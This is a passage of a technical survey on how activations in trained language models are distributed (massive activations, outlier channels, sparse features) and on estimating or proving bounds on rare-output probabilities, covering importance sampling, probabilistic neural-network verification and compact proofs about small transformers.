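Researchers measure activations in a trained language model by fixing its weights and running it on text. They rely on measurement because theorems about wide networks do not determine how these activations are distributed. A transformer keeps one vector per token, called the residual stream, whose several thousand coordinates are called channels. Each attention or MLP block adds its output to this vector. In most current models, a normalization step (usually RMSNorm) rescales a copy of the vector to a standard length before it enters the next block.

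### Outlier channels and massive activations

Tim Dettmers and colleagues reported in 2022 that a few channels in the OPT and BLOOM models had much larger values than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) described even larger values, limited to a few channels and a few tokens, in Llama 2, Mistral, Falcon and other models. An activation is usually called massive if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is more than 1,000 times the median absolute value in the same token's vector.

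*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 newer models, each run on the same 5,000 documents (about 19.5 million tokens). Twenty of them met the criterion in at least one layer. The table gives the largest value in one representative layer of each model.

| Model | Largest activation | Median size in the same vector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
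| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.578 | 2,600 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | 5,600 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | 2,800 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,200 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,000 |

Model size does not predict these values. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B are similar in size, but the maximum for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs, is 23 times lower. The measured maxima are not proven bounds, but if we treat the documents as independent draws, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 5,000 further documents from the same source would exceed a model's maximum.

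A single massive value can make a Gaussian approximation of its channel very inaccurate. Suppose a channel equals 1,000 on one token in 4,000 and is standard normal on all others. Its standard deviation is 15.8. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance puts about 80% of values outside ±4, but the true share is 0.03%. It also assigns a probability below 10⁻⁷⁰⁰ to values above 900, which actually occur on one token in 4,000.

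### A quadratic block with a non-Gaussian input

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how massive activations arise in Llama and Qwen models. Qwen3 8B has 72 blocks, counting attention and MLP blocks separately. Block 14 adds the massive values, which stay in the residual stream until blocks 70 and 72 add values of opposite sign. Chen and colleagues found that activations in Gemma and Qwen3.5 instead grow more gradually and often peak in late layers.

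The first token of a text is the most reliable trigger of massive activations. In Qwen3 8B, 99.93% of the vocabulary produces them when placed first. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention blocks apply the same linear map to it in every text. Periods and line breaks can also trigger massive activations, because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

For these tokens, the MLP block responsible in Llama 2 7B is nearly quadratic. In each affected channel, its output is approximately

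λ (s·h)²,

where h is the normalized input, s is a fixed direction of length 1 that the affected channels share, and λ is a large constant. The vector h has 4,096 channels and a squared length of 4,096, so an input that points exactly along s gives an output of 4,096λ. If the channels of h were independent standard normals, s·h would be standard normal too. The average output would be λ, and an output of 4,096λ would require s·h to lie 64 standard deviations from its mean. The Gaussian assumption about the input fails here even though the quadratic approximation of the block works.

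Researchers still disagree about how general this mechanism is. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces massive activations to the weights of one layer, but *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an explanation from other 2026 work holds for only a few models. It proposes instead that a single channel turns on massive activations when its value is extreme enough.

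Massive activations at the first position hardly vary between texts, so using a separate mean and covariance for that position should remove much of the error. Periods and line breaks are harder to treat this way because their positions depend on the text.

### What kurtosis measures

Studies of outliers often report excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tracks it during the training of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and a model with linear attention, which doesn't use softmax. In Qwen3, kurtosis was higher in attention than in MLPs, and high values often accumulated in the last four layers. The linear-attention model generally had lighter tails. Large values moved between channels early in training and later settled in a few fixed ones.

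Dong and colleagues compute one kurtosis for a whole tensor, pooling its tokens and channels. A large pooled value does not prove that the layer is non-Gaussian, because pooling mixes channels that can have very different scales. For example, if a layer has 2,048 independent Gaussian channels with mean zero, and one has a standard deviation 50 times that of the others, the layer is exactly Gaussian but its pooled excess kurtosis is about 1,855.

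A distribution with zero excess kurtosis need not be Gaussian. A variable that equals 0 with probability 2/3 and ±√3 with probability 1/6 each has the same first five moments as a standard normal, but it is never more than √3 standard deviations from its mean. The mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis together therefore do not determine the tails.

### Training without outliers

Several groups have removed outliers by changing how they build or train the model, mainly so that it still works when its numbers are stored with few bits. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines three changes in a 1.4-billion-parameter model. It replaces the Adam optimizer with Muon for all weights except the embeddings, uses one scale for all channels in each normalization layer, and adds a learned matrix next to the embeddings.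 After 100 billion training tokens, the excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for a standard model, and the average benchmark score was almost the same (41.4 against 41.5). Changing the optimizer alone is not enough, since four other versions trained with Muon still had values between 67 and 1,575.

Adam can favour individual channels because it rescales each weight's update separately. Nelson Elhage and colleagues investigated this effect in 2023 under the name "privileged basis". Muon instead transforms each matrix of updates as a whole. Switching optimizers only at fine-tuning has less effect. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found only small differences in activation kurtosis between models fine-tuned with Adam and with Muon.

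Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch to see which design choices affect massive activations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Version | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 12,275 |
| Linear layers instead of MLPs | 12.5 | 688 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 520 |
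| Bounded function (DynamicTanh) instead of normalization | 10.0 | 153 |
| Extra normalization, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 92 |

The last three versions predict text at least as well as the standard one, so massive activations are not necessary for good performance. *μnit Scaling* (2025) reports similar success with a different way of scaling weights. Its models with 1 to 13 billion parameters had no outliers in the inputs to their blocks, while standard models of every size had them.

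### Sparse features

Removing outliers does not make activations jointly Gaussian, because a model may represent information in directions not aligned with single channels. Researchers look for such directions with sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. In 2024 Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active per token.

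A channel can look Gaussian even when every feature is sparse. Suppose 10,000 independent features contribute equally to a channel, and each has a fixed strength on one token in 1,000 and is zero otherwise. Each feature has an excess kurtosis of about 995, but the channel's is 10,000 times smaller, about 0.1. Every channel can therefore have low kurtosis even if rare events occur along other directions, and a harmful output may depend on one of those events.

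### A test on rare outputs

Wu and Hilton tested how well several methods estimate the small probability that a particular token is a transformer's top prediction. The transformers had 1, 2 or 4 layers and a residual stream of 512 channels. They drew inputs from eight distributions in which each token is independent, such as hexadecimal strings, Python code, Spanish words and a simple pattern-completion prompt.

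The experiments used up to 256 target tokens for each distribution and model, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ as measured over 2³² (about 4.3 billion) runs. Each method had a budget of roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 2³² runs, so its reference probability is uncertain by roughly half.

Two of the methods extrapolate from activations:

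- Gaussian Logit Difference uses the logits, the scores that the model gives to each possible next token. It records the target's logit minus the highest logit and estimates from the mean and standard deviation how often this difference reaches zero. The formula has the shape of a Gaussian tail, with four constants fitted to known probabilities.
- Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits the final activation vector into a part along one important direction and an uncorrelated remainder. It then treats the two parts as independent and combines every first part with every remainder, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones. "Quadratic" refers to this number of combinations, since the method does not fit a quadratic function.

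The other two methods are forms of importance sampling. They draw inputs from a new distribution q under which the event is more common, and weight each input that produces the event by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution. The first, ITGIS, uses gradients to find tokens that favor the event and makes them more likely at each position separately. The second, MHIS, takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that produce the event together.

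The table converts Wu and Hilton's squared errors in the logarithm of the probability into typical error factors. A factor of 5 means an estimate is typically five times too high or too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
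| ITGIS | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| MHIS | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The Gaussian method barely beats a constant guess, even with its four fitted constants. The mean and standard deviation describe the bulk of the logit differences, but the event depends on their extreme tail. Quadratic Logit Decomposition does better because it keeps the measured shape of both parts, but it assumes that the parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples and found that its accuracy levelled off below that of importance sampling, which suggests that the independence assumption is the main source of error.

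On average, ITGIS did best on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. Results differed greatly between input distributions. For the 4-layer model, for example, MHIS was by far the best method on the pattern-completion prompt but did worse than Quadratic Logit Decomposition on Spanish words.

Importance sampling has the opposite weakness to extrapolation, because it must find inputs that cause the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

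None of the four methods gives an upper bound on the probability. The raw ITGIS estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20 times the true probability at most 5% of the time. Dividing it by 20 therefore gives a lower bound with 95% confidence. A safety guarantee would require an upper bound, and an estimate of zero may only mean that the search failed.

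### Polynomial approximations of trained MLPs

*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) approximates a one-hidden-layer MLP by the linear or quadratic function with the smallest mean squared error for Gaussian inputs. This is the same as cutting off each neuron's Hermite expansion after degree 1 or 2. The linear approximation f(x) ≈ β·x + α has coefficients β = Cov(x)⁻¹ Cov(x, f(x)) and α = E[f(x)] − β·E[x]. The exact one-layer formulas give every average needed to compute them.

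How much is lost depends on how often a neuron is active. For one ReLU neuron with a Gaussian pre-activation, the Hermite coefficients give the following shares of the activation's variance:

| Share of inputs on which the neuron is active | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 97% |
| 16% | 37% | 80% |
| 2.3% | 9% | 35% |

So a quadratic function approximates a neuron very well when the neuron is active half the time, but poorly when the neuron is rarely active.

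Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a ReLU network trained to recognize handwritten digits, using artificial inputs from a mixture of Gaussians that imitates the digits. At the end of training, the quadratic approximation still explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs. The linear approximation got much worse between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, while the quadratic one hardly changed, which suggests that the network was learning mostly quadratic features then. Removing just four of the linear approximation's directions from the images cut the network's accuracy to below 50%, so the linear approximation still captured much of what the classifier relied on.

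The quadratic result was only partly closed-form. Belrose and Rigg started from the solution for standard normal inputs and adjusted it by gradient descent on samples, because an image with 784 pixels has 307,720 products of pairs of pixels, and the covariance matrix of those products has about 95 billion entries.

An approximation that explains 95% of the variance in a network's output gives only a weak guarantee about individual outputs. By Markov's inequality, the network and its approximation differ by more than one standard deviation of the output on at most 5% of inputs. This bound is far too coarse for events with a probability of one in a billion.

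The digit classifier is also weak evidence about language models, whose MLPs do not receive Gaussian inputs. Belrose and Rigg point out that transformers perform about as well when trained with purely quadratic layers in place of MLPs, but this does not show that a quadratic function approximates an ordinary trained MLP. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) avoids the Gaussian assumption by fitting a linear replacement for each transformer MLP to 10,000 tokens of real text. It evaluates the replacements by perplexity, which averages over tokens and is therefore insensitive to rare failures.

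### Embeddings trained to be Gaussian

Networks can also be trained to produce Gaussian activations. *LeJEPA* (2025) does this for embeddings, the vectors that a network outputs to represent its inputs. The network learns to predict the embedding of one view of an input from another view. An additional training term, SIGReg, pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same variance in every direction, by projecting them onto random directions and comparing each projection with a Gaussian.

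*LeJEPA* claims to prove that the isotropic Gaussian is the target distribution that minimizes expected prediction error over broad families of later tasks. This does not establish that a trained network reaches that distribution. Random projections are also a weak test of whether activations are Gaussian, because a projection that mixes many independent sparse features can look almost Gaussian.

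*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) found that the trained embeddings do not follow the isotropic Gaussian they are trained to match. In an isotropic Gaussian, a vector's length is independent of its direction, but the prediction part of the training makes the two depend on each other. Das and Chaudhari instead matched the distributions of length and direction separately, without requiring independence. On the image collection ImageNet-1k, their method reached the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data, and its final accuracy was 1.8 points higher.

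## Proved bounds for one given network

Proofs for one given network and input distribution offer the strongest assurance about the network's moments and failure probabilities. But the computation they require can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so most published proofs are for small networks.

### Why exact means are hard to compute

A ReLU network can evaluate a logical formula. Take a formula in which m clauses must all hold, and each clause requires at least one of three conditions of the form "xᵢ is true" or "xᵢ is false". Encode true as 1 and false as 0, and write "xᵢ is false" as 1 − xᵢ. If a, b and c are the values of a clause's three conditions, max(0, 1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. The network

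f(x) = max(0, 1 − Σⱼ max(0, 1 − aⱼ − bⱼ − cⱼ)), summed over the m clauses,

therefore outputs 1 if every clause holds and 0 otherwise. It has only m + 1 hidden neurons, in two layers.

The formula "(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃)", for example, fails for the inputs (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Over the eight equally likely inputs, the network's mean output is 6/8, the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. With d variables, multiplying the mean by 2ᵈ gives the number of satisfying assignments. Counting them is as hard as any problem in #P, the class of problems of counting solutions that are each easy to check, so computing exact means is #P-hard.

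Approximating the mean within a constant factor is also hard. The approximation must be 0 if no assignment satisfies the formula, because the mean is then 0, and positive otherwise. Computing it would therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable, which is NP-hard.

Gaussian inputs do not make the problem easier. Two extra neurons per variable can apply to each Gaussian input a ramp function that rises from 0 to 1 over a distance 1/K. The probability that any input falls on the sloped part of its ramp is at most about 0.4d/K. With K = d × 2ᵈ, the error in the count is below 1/2, so rounding gives the exact number. This K is huge, but can be written in only slightly more than d binary digits.

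Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved a closely related result in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*. They matched satisfying assignments one-to-one with inputs that violate a safety property, and concluded that counting the violating inputs is #P-complete. Their result covers failure probabilities under uniformly distributed inputs.

A small additive error is much easier to reach. About 18,500 random inputs are enough to estimate the mean of an output between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whatever the number of variables. Nobody knows an efficient deterministic method that does this for every network. ReLU networks can simulate any Boolean circuit, so finding one would prove that every decision problem with an efficient randomized algorithm also has an efficient deterministic one. These results concern the hardest networks, and a particular network may be much easier.

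### Adding up bounds over cells

The most direct method cuts the input space into cells and proves a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the output in each cell C. Weighting the bounds by the cells' probabilities gives

Σ P(C) l(C) ≤ E[f(x)] ≤ Σ P(C) u(C).

Bounding the square or a higher power of the output in each cell gives bounds on the other moments in the same way.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to bound a cell. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. The small network from the start, y = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) + max(x₁ − x₂, 0), now has both inputs uniform between −1 and 1. Each pre-activation lies between −2 and 2, so each activation lies between 0 and 2 and the output between 0 and 4. The true mean of the output is 2/3.

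Linear bounds are tighter. If a pre-activation z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its ReLU activation is at most u(z − l)/(u − l) and at least αz for any α between 0 and 1. If z cannot change sign within the cell, the ReLU is linear there and needs no approximation. Substituting these bounds layer by layer gives two linear functions of the input that bound the output from below and above. Their means are easy to compute, unlike the mean of the network's output. Many verifiers use CROWN, a tool based on this idea.

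| Equal cells | Bounds on the mean from intervals | Bounds on the mean from linear functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| 4 | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 16 | 0.25 to 1.25 | 0.625 to 0.75 |

Doubling the number of cells per axis halves the gap with interval bounds and quarters it with linear bounds. Getting the gap below 0.01 takes 160,000 cells with interval bounds and 225 with linear bounds. With 16 cells, the linear bounds are exact in the eight cells that no kink crosses, so only the other eight need to be cut further.

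A full grid is impossible in high dimensions, since even two cells per axis give 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, cells for 256 inputs. Interval arithmetic also gives looser bounds in wide layers, because it adds up the uncertainties of all the neurons in a layer as if they all reached their worst values together. In a random ReLU network of width n with weight variance 2/n, where half of the neurons in each layer are on throughout the cell and the rest are off, the intervals grow by a factor of about √(n/π) per layer. At width 256 this factor is about 9, which compounds to about 6,600 over four layers.

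### Choosing the next cut

Branch and bound avoids a full grid by cutting only the cells that still need it. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, use it to bound the probability that the output satisfies a given condition. The algorithm starts with a single cell that covers the whole input space, a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, and then repeats four steps:

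1. Select the undecided cells with the largest probability.
2. Compute linear bounds on the output in each of them.
3. Where the condition certainly holds, add the cell's probability to the lower bound. Where it certainly fails, subtract the probability from the upper bound.
4. Cut each remaining cell in two along the axis that promises the greatest improvement, according to a quick calculation with intervals.

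The true probability always lies between the two bounds, so one can stop the algorithm at any time. Boetius and colleagues also prove that the bounds converge to the true value for a suitable choice of cuts, provided outputs exactly on the boundary of the condition have probability zero. They do not account for rounding errors.

Bounds on probabilities also give bounds on a mean. If the output f lies between 0 and 1, its mean is at least the average of P(f ≥ k/100) over k = 1 to 100, and exceeds that average by at most 0.01. Bounding the mean this way requires a separate calculation for each of the 100 thresholds.

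Boetius and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, each with 5 inputs and 6 layers of 50 neurons. For three of these networks, they bounded how often the output violates a safety property when the inputs are uniformly distributed. For one network, the bounds were 0.17% and 2.92% after ten seconds, and 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour. An earlier tool, ProVe_SLR, took almost nine hours to compute the exact rate of 1.43%.

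They also checked whether networks that predict a person's income treat men and women similarly. With ten neurons and up to seven inputs, the method gave an answer in less than 30 minutes. With eight inputs, it gave no answer within an hour, although all inputs were discrete. On a version with four inputs, networks with up to 10,000 neurons took hardly longer to check than small ones. But the larger networks were no more accurate and may have learned equally simple decision rules, so this result does not show that network size generally has little effect on checking time.

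Cutting along a fixed axis can create many unnecessary cells where the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs is slanted or curved. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) first run the network on random inputs and keep mainly those whose outputs are close to the boundary. They then fit a regression tree, which divides the cell into boxes that follow the boundary as closely as possible, and use CROWN to check each box. They use the samples only to choose where to cut, so the bounds are still proved.

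Li and colleagues bounded the probability of a safe output for nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs. Their upper and lower bounds were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points apart after 47 to 386 seconds on a graphics processor. Plain branch and bound did not finish within two hours. On a rocket-landing controller with 9 inputs, the gap between their bounds ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points. They acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

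These gaps are too wide to certify that failures are rare. An upper bound on the failure probability includes the probability of every undecided cell, so certifying a rate of one in a billion requires the undecided cells to have a total probability of at most one in a billion. For the ACAS Xu network with the narrowest gap, Li and colleagues proved only that failures occur on at most 1.5% of inputs. They also stopped refining cells with a probability below 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻³ for the rocket controller.

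### Using linear bounds without cells

Linear bounds can give a probability directly, without cutting the input space. Suppose f(x) ≥ a·x + b for all inputs in a region, and x is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. Then

P(f(x) > 0) ≥ Φ( (a·μ + b)/√(aᵀΣa) ) − P(x lies outside the region).

*PROVEN* (2018) applies this idea to the linear bounds of CROWN and similar tools. It improves on worst-case analysis mainly because the noise partly cancels. Suppose 784 pixels each receive independent noise between −ε and ε, and all entries of a equal 1. In the worst case, the noise shifts a·x by 784ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of a shift above about 120ε in a given direction is at most one in 10,000. If the linear bound stayed the same, one could therefore allow about 6.5 times as much noise at 99.99% probability. In practice the gain is smaller, because the linear bounds get looser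 as the region grows.

*PROVEN* takes a small fraction of a second but has no way to tighten an inconclusive bound. *BaB-prob*, by Wang and Tsiotras (2025), tightens the bound by splitting on neurons instead of input axes. It treats negative and non-negative values of a pre-activation as separate cases. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the bounds on the rest of the network improve. Neurons whose pre-activations cannot change sign in the region need no split, so the method can handle networks with many inputs as long as the noise is small. If every neuron needed a split, the number of cases could double with each one.

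Splitting on neurons makes the probabilities harder to compute. When the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is a product of one-dimensional probabilities. Each neuron split cuts the input space with a slanted plane, so after several splits the region is a polytope whose probability has no such formula. Wang and Tsiotras prove that their method is correct and always finishes if these probabilities are exact. In their experiments they estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the published results are confidence statements, with confidence above 99.99% in nearly all cases.

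Wang and Tsiotras added Gaussian noise to correctly classified images and checked whether the network's classification stayed the same with a probability of at least 95%. Within two minutes per image, their method settled 57% of cases for a digit classifier with 10 hidden layers of width 1,024, and all cases for a network of the same shape trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have only 5 inputs, it settled 48%, compared with 92% for the method of Boetius and colleagues. Cutting the input space, as Boetius and colleagues do, therefore works better than Wang and Tsiotras's splitting on neurons when there are few inputs, but worse when there are many. The image results cover small noise around a single image, which is a much easier problem than bounding the average over all images.

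### Bounds from two moments of the input

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, assume only that the mean and covariance of the input are known. They describe each non-linear function by linear and quadratic constraints. For ReLU, the activation a and pre-activation z satisfy

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0.

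A semidefinite program, which is an optimization over matrices without negative eigenvalues, then gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

The mean and covariance of the input x can bound the probability of a violation, by the argument behind Chebyshev's inequality. Suppose a quadratic function q(x) is never negative and is at least 1 at every input that violates the property. The probability of a violation is then at most E[q(x)], which depends only on those two moments. The quadratic constraints on the neurons help prove that q is at least 1 at every violating input.

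Such a bound holds for every input distribution with the given mean and covariance, which is useful when we do not know the exact distribution. But this generality often makes small probabilities impossible to certify, just as Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound of nearly 3% at six standard deviations. The method also scales poorly. In the experiments of Wang and Tsiotras, a semidefinite verifier ran out of memory or exceeded the time limit on all but toy networks.

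*Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) proposes another way to handle incomplete knowledge of the inputs. It represents each input by intervals with attached probabilities, and the dependence between inputs by a set of copulas, which describe how variables depend on each other separately from their individual distributions. The method gives valid bounds on the probability that the outputs satisfy a linear condition, but it has not yet been implemented and tested.

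Some methods with similar names give weaker guarantees. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses samples to narrow the ranges of the neurons, so its tighter bounds hold only at a chosen confidence level. A 2023 method by Joshua Pilipovsky and colleagues computes the output distribution from characteristic functions, but according to Wang and Tsiotras it assumes that the neurons within a layer are independent.

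The table summarizes the main experiments. The gap is the difference between the upper and lower bounds on a probability, in percentage points. ProbStar is an earlier method for ReLU networks that follows their linear pieces. The experiments used different input distributions and computers, so only results from the same experiment are directly comparable.

| Method | Network | Inputs | Time | Tightness |
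|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boetius and colleagues | ACAS Xu, 6 layers of 50 | 5 | 1 hour | gap of 0.2 to 0.6 |
| ProVe_SLR | the same three networks | 5 | 4.6 to 12.4 hours | exact |
| Boetius and colleagues | income prediction, 1 layer of 10 | 7 | under 30 minutes | settled the fairness question |
| Boetius and colleagues | income prediction, 1 layer of 10 | 8 | over 1 hour | no answer |
| Li and colleagues | ACAS Xu, 6 layers of 50 | 5 | 47 to 386 seconds | gap of 1.5 to 7.6 |
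| ProbStar | the same nine networks | 5 | 145 to 747 seconds | gap of 4.6 to 12.0 |
| Li and colleagues | rocket controller, 5 layers of 20 | 9 | 13 to 34 seconds | gap of 8 to 65 |
| ProbStar | rocket controller, 5 layers of 20 | 9 | 117 to 225 seconds | gap of 36 to 83 |
| *PROVEN* | digit classifier, 10 layers of 1,024 | 784 | 0.05 seconds | settled 7% of cases |
| Wang and Tsiotras | digit classifier, 10 layers of 1,024 | 784 | 65 seconds on average | settled 57% of cases, by sampling |
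| *PROVEN* | CIFAR-10 classifier, 10 layers of 1,024 | 3,072 | 0.05 seconds | settled 50% of cases |
| Wang and Tsiotras | CIFAR-10 classifier, 10 layers of 1,024 | 3,072 | 7 seconds on average | settled all cases, by sampling |

### Replacing distributions with finite mixtures

One can also approximate the whole distribution of each layer's output and track the error. *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2024) does this at a fixed list of inputs for networks with random weights. The weights may be correlated and have different distributions, so the method also covers trained Bayesian networks, whose weights remain random.

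At a fixed input, Gaussian weights make the first layer's pre-activations Gaussian. The method replaces this Gaussian with a finite set of points, each with its own probability. It can apply the non-linear function to each point exactly, and multiplying the result by the next layer's Gaussian weights gives a new Gaussian. Together, these Gaussians form a mixture, which the method again replaces with points before the next non-linear function. At every step, it bounds the error in W₂ distance and adds it to the error carried forward. Adams and colleagues prove that a large enough mixture makes the total error as small as desired, but deeper networks require more computation.

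When the weights are fixed and the inputs are random, the points stay points, and one simply runs the network on each of them. Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance*, study this version for general non-linear functions, including a ten-dimensional neural network model. They divide the input space into regions R₁, …, R_N and move all the probability in region Rₖ to a point cₖ. The W₂ error of this replacement is at most

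√( Σ E[ ‖x − cₖ‖² ; x in Rₖ ] ), summed over the N regions,

where each term averages the squared distance over the inputs in that region and counts all others as zero. If the network never stretches distances by more than a factor K, the error in the output distribution is at most K times as large. This also bounds the error in the mean output. The method of Figueiredo and colleagues also allows the input distribution itself to be uncertain, as long as it lies within a known Wasserstein distance of a reference distribution.

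High dimensions are a problem here too. For a single standard Gaussian input, one point at zero has an error of 1, and the best two points reduce it to 0.60. For 256 independent such inputs, one point has an error of 16, and halving it takes at least 2²⁵⁶ points by Shannon's rate-distortion theorem, as many as in a grid with two cells per axis. Fewer points may be enough if the output depends on only a few directions of the input, but the proof must then show that it does.

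### Why the error bound grows with depth

A bound carried through a network must allow for the worst possible stretching at every layer. The most a weight matrix can stretch any vector is its largest singular value. For a large n × n matrix with independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/n, this value is close to 2. A random ReLU network with layers of width n has weights of variance 2/n, which raises the value to about 2√2, or 2.83. ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so the worst-case factor for the whole layer is also about 2√2.

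Over 32 layers, the product is (2√2)³² = 2⁴⁸, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. Guaranteeing a final error of 0.01 would require an input error below 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is smaller than the usual rounding error in 16-digit arithmetic.

An error typically grows much less than the proved bound, which grows by a factor of 2⁴⁸. With this weight variance, a small error vector in a typical direction keeps the same squared length on average from layer to layer, as the activation vector does.

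The difference arises because the direction that one layer stretches most is usually not the one the next layer stretches most. For a linear network with 32 square layers and weight variance 1/n, multiplying the layers' worst-case factors gives 2³², or about 4.3 billion. The largest singular value of the product of all 32 matrices is only about 9.4 in the limit of large width. Bounding the layers together would therefore be far more accurate than bounding them one at a time.

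For a linear network, one can compute the exact worst-case stretching factor from the product of the weight matrices. For a ReLU network, the matrices depend on which neurons are active, and the number of possible patterns grows exponentially. Aladin Virmaux and Kevin Scaman proved in 2018 that computing this factor exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks. Proving a tighter bound requires additional information about how the particular network's layers work together. Researchers have obtained such information for some small transformers by reverse-engineering them.

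## Short proofs about small trained transformers

Mechanistic interpretability is the effort to work out a trained network's algorithm from its weights. Knowing the algorithm can shorten a proof about the network's average behaviour, because the proof can then treat many inputs together. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. Accuracy over all inputs is a first moment, like a failure probability, and they proved a lower bound on it for each transformer.

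Each proof consists of a general theorem and a record of a program's run. The program reads a network's weights and returns a number, and the theorem guarantees that, for any network with this architecture, the number never exceeds that network's true accuracy. The record is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

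### How the networks find the largest number

In the main experiment, the input is a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, which gives 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) equally likely inputs. The network has one attention layer, no MLP and 8,320 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks from different random seeds, which averaged 99.92% accuracy.

Let q be the last number in the list. Apart from small terms that depend on position, the network's logits are

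d(q) + Σ αᵢ v(tᵢ), with αᵢ = exp(s(q, tᵢ)) / Σ exp(s(q, tⱼ)),

where the sums run over the four numbers tᵢ. The attention score s determines how much weight each number receives, v(t) is the list of 64 logits that the number t contributes, and d(q) is a direct contribution from the last number.

The score s rises by about 1.24 whenever t increases by one, almost regardless of q, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. The contribution v(t) mainly raises the logit of t, and d(q) is small. The network therefore attends to the largest number and copies it. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only one input in 7,000 has no larger number.

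### From every input to a few combinations

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. It gives the exact accuracy and takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Let m be the largest number in the list and r a wrong answer. The network prefers m to r if the logit of r minus the logit of m is negative. Multiplying this difference by the positive denominator of the attention weights turns the condition into

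Σ exp(s(q, tᵢ)) (dᵣ(q) + vᵣ(tᵢ)) < 0,

where dᵣ and vᵣ are the contributions to r minus those to m. The left side has one separate term for each number. For an input made up of a, b, m and q, it equals the average of the left sides for (a, a, m, q) and (b, b, m, q). If the network answers both of those correctly, it must also answer the original input correctly.

The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Ignoring order, there are fewer than 200,000 combinations, and the proof assumes the least favourable order for the position terms. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of possible values. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer than brute force, and proves an average accuracy of 95.3%.

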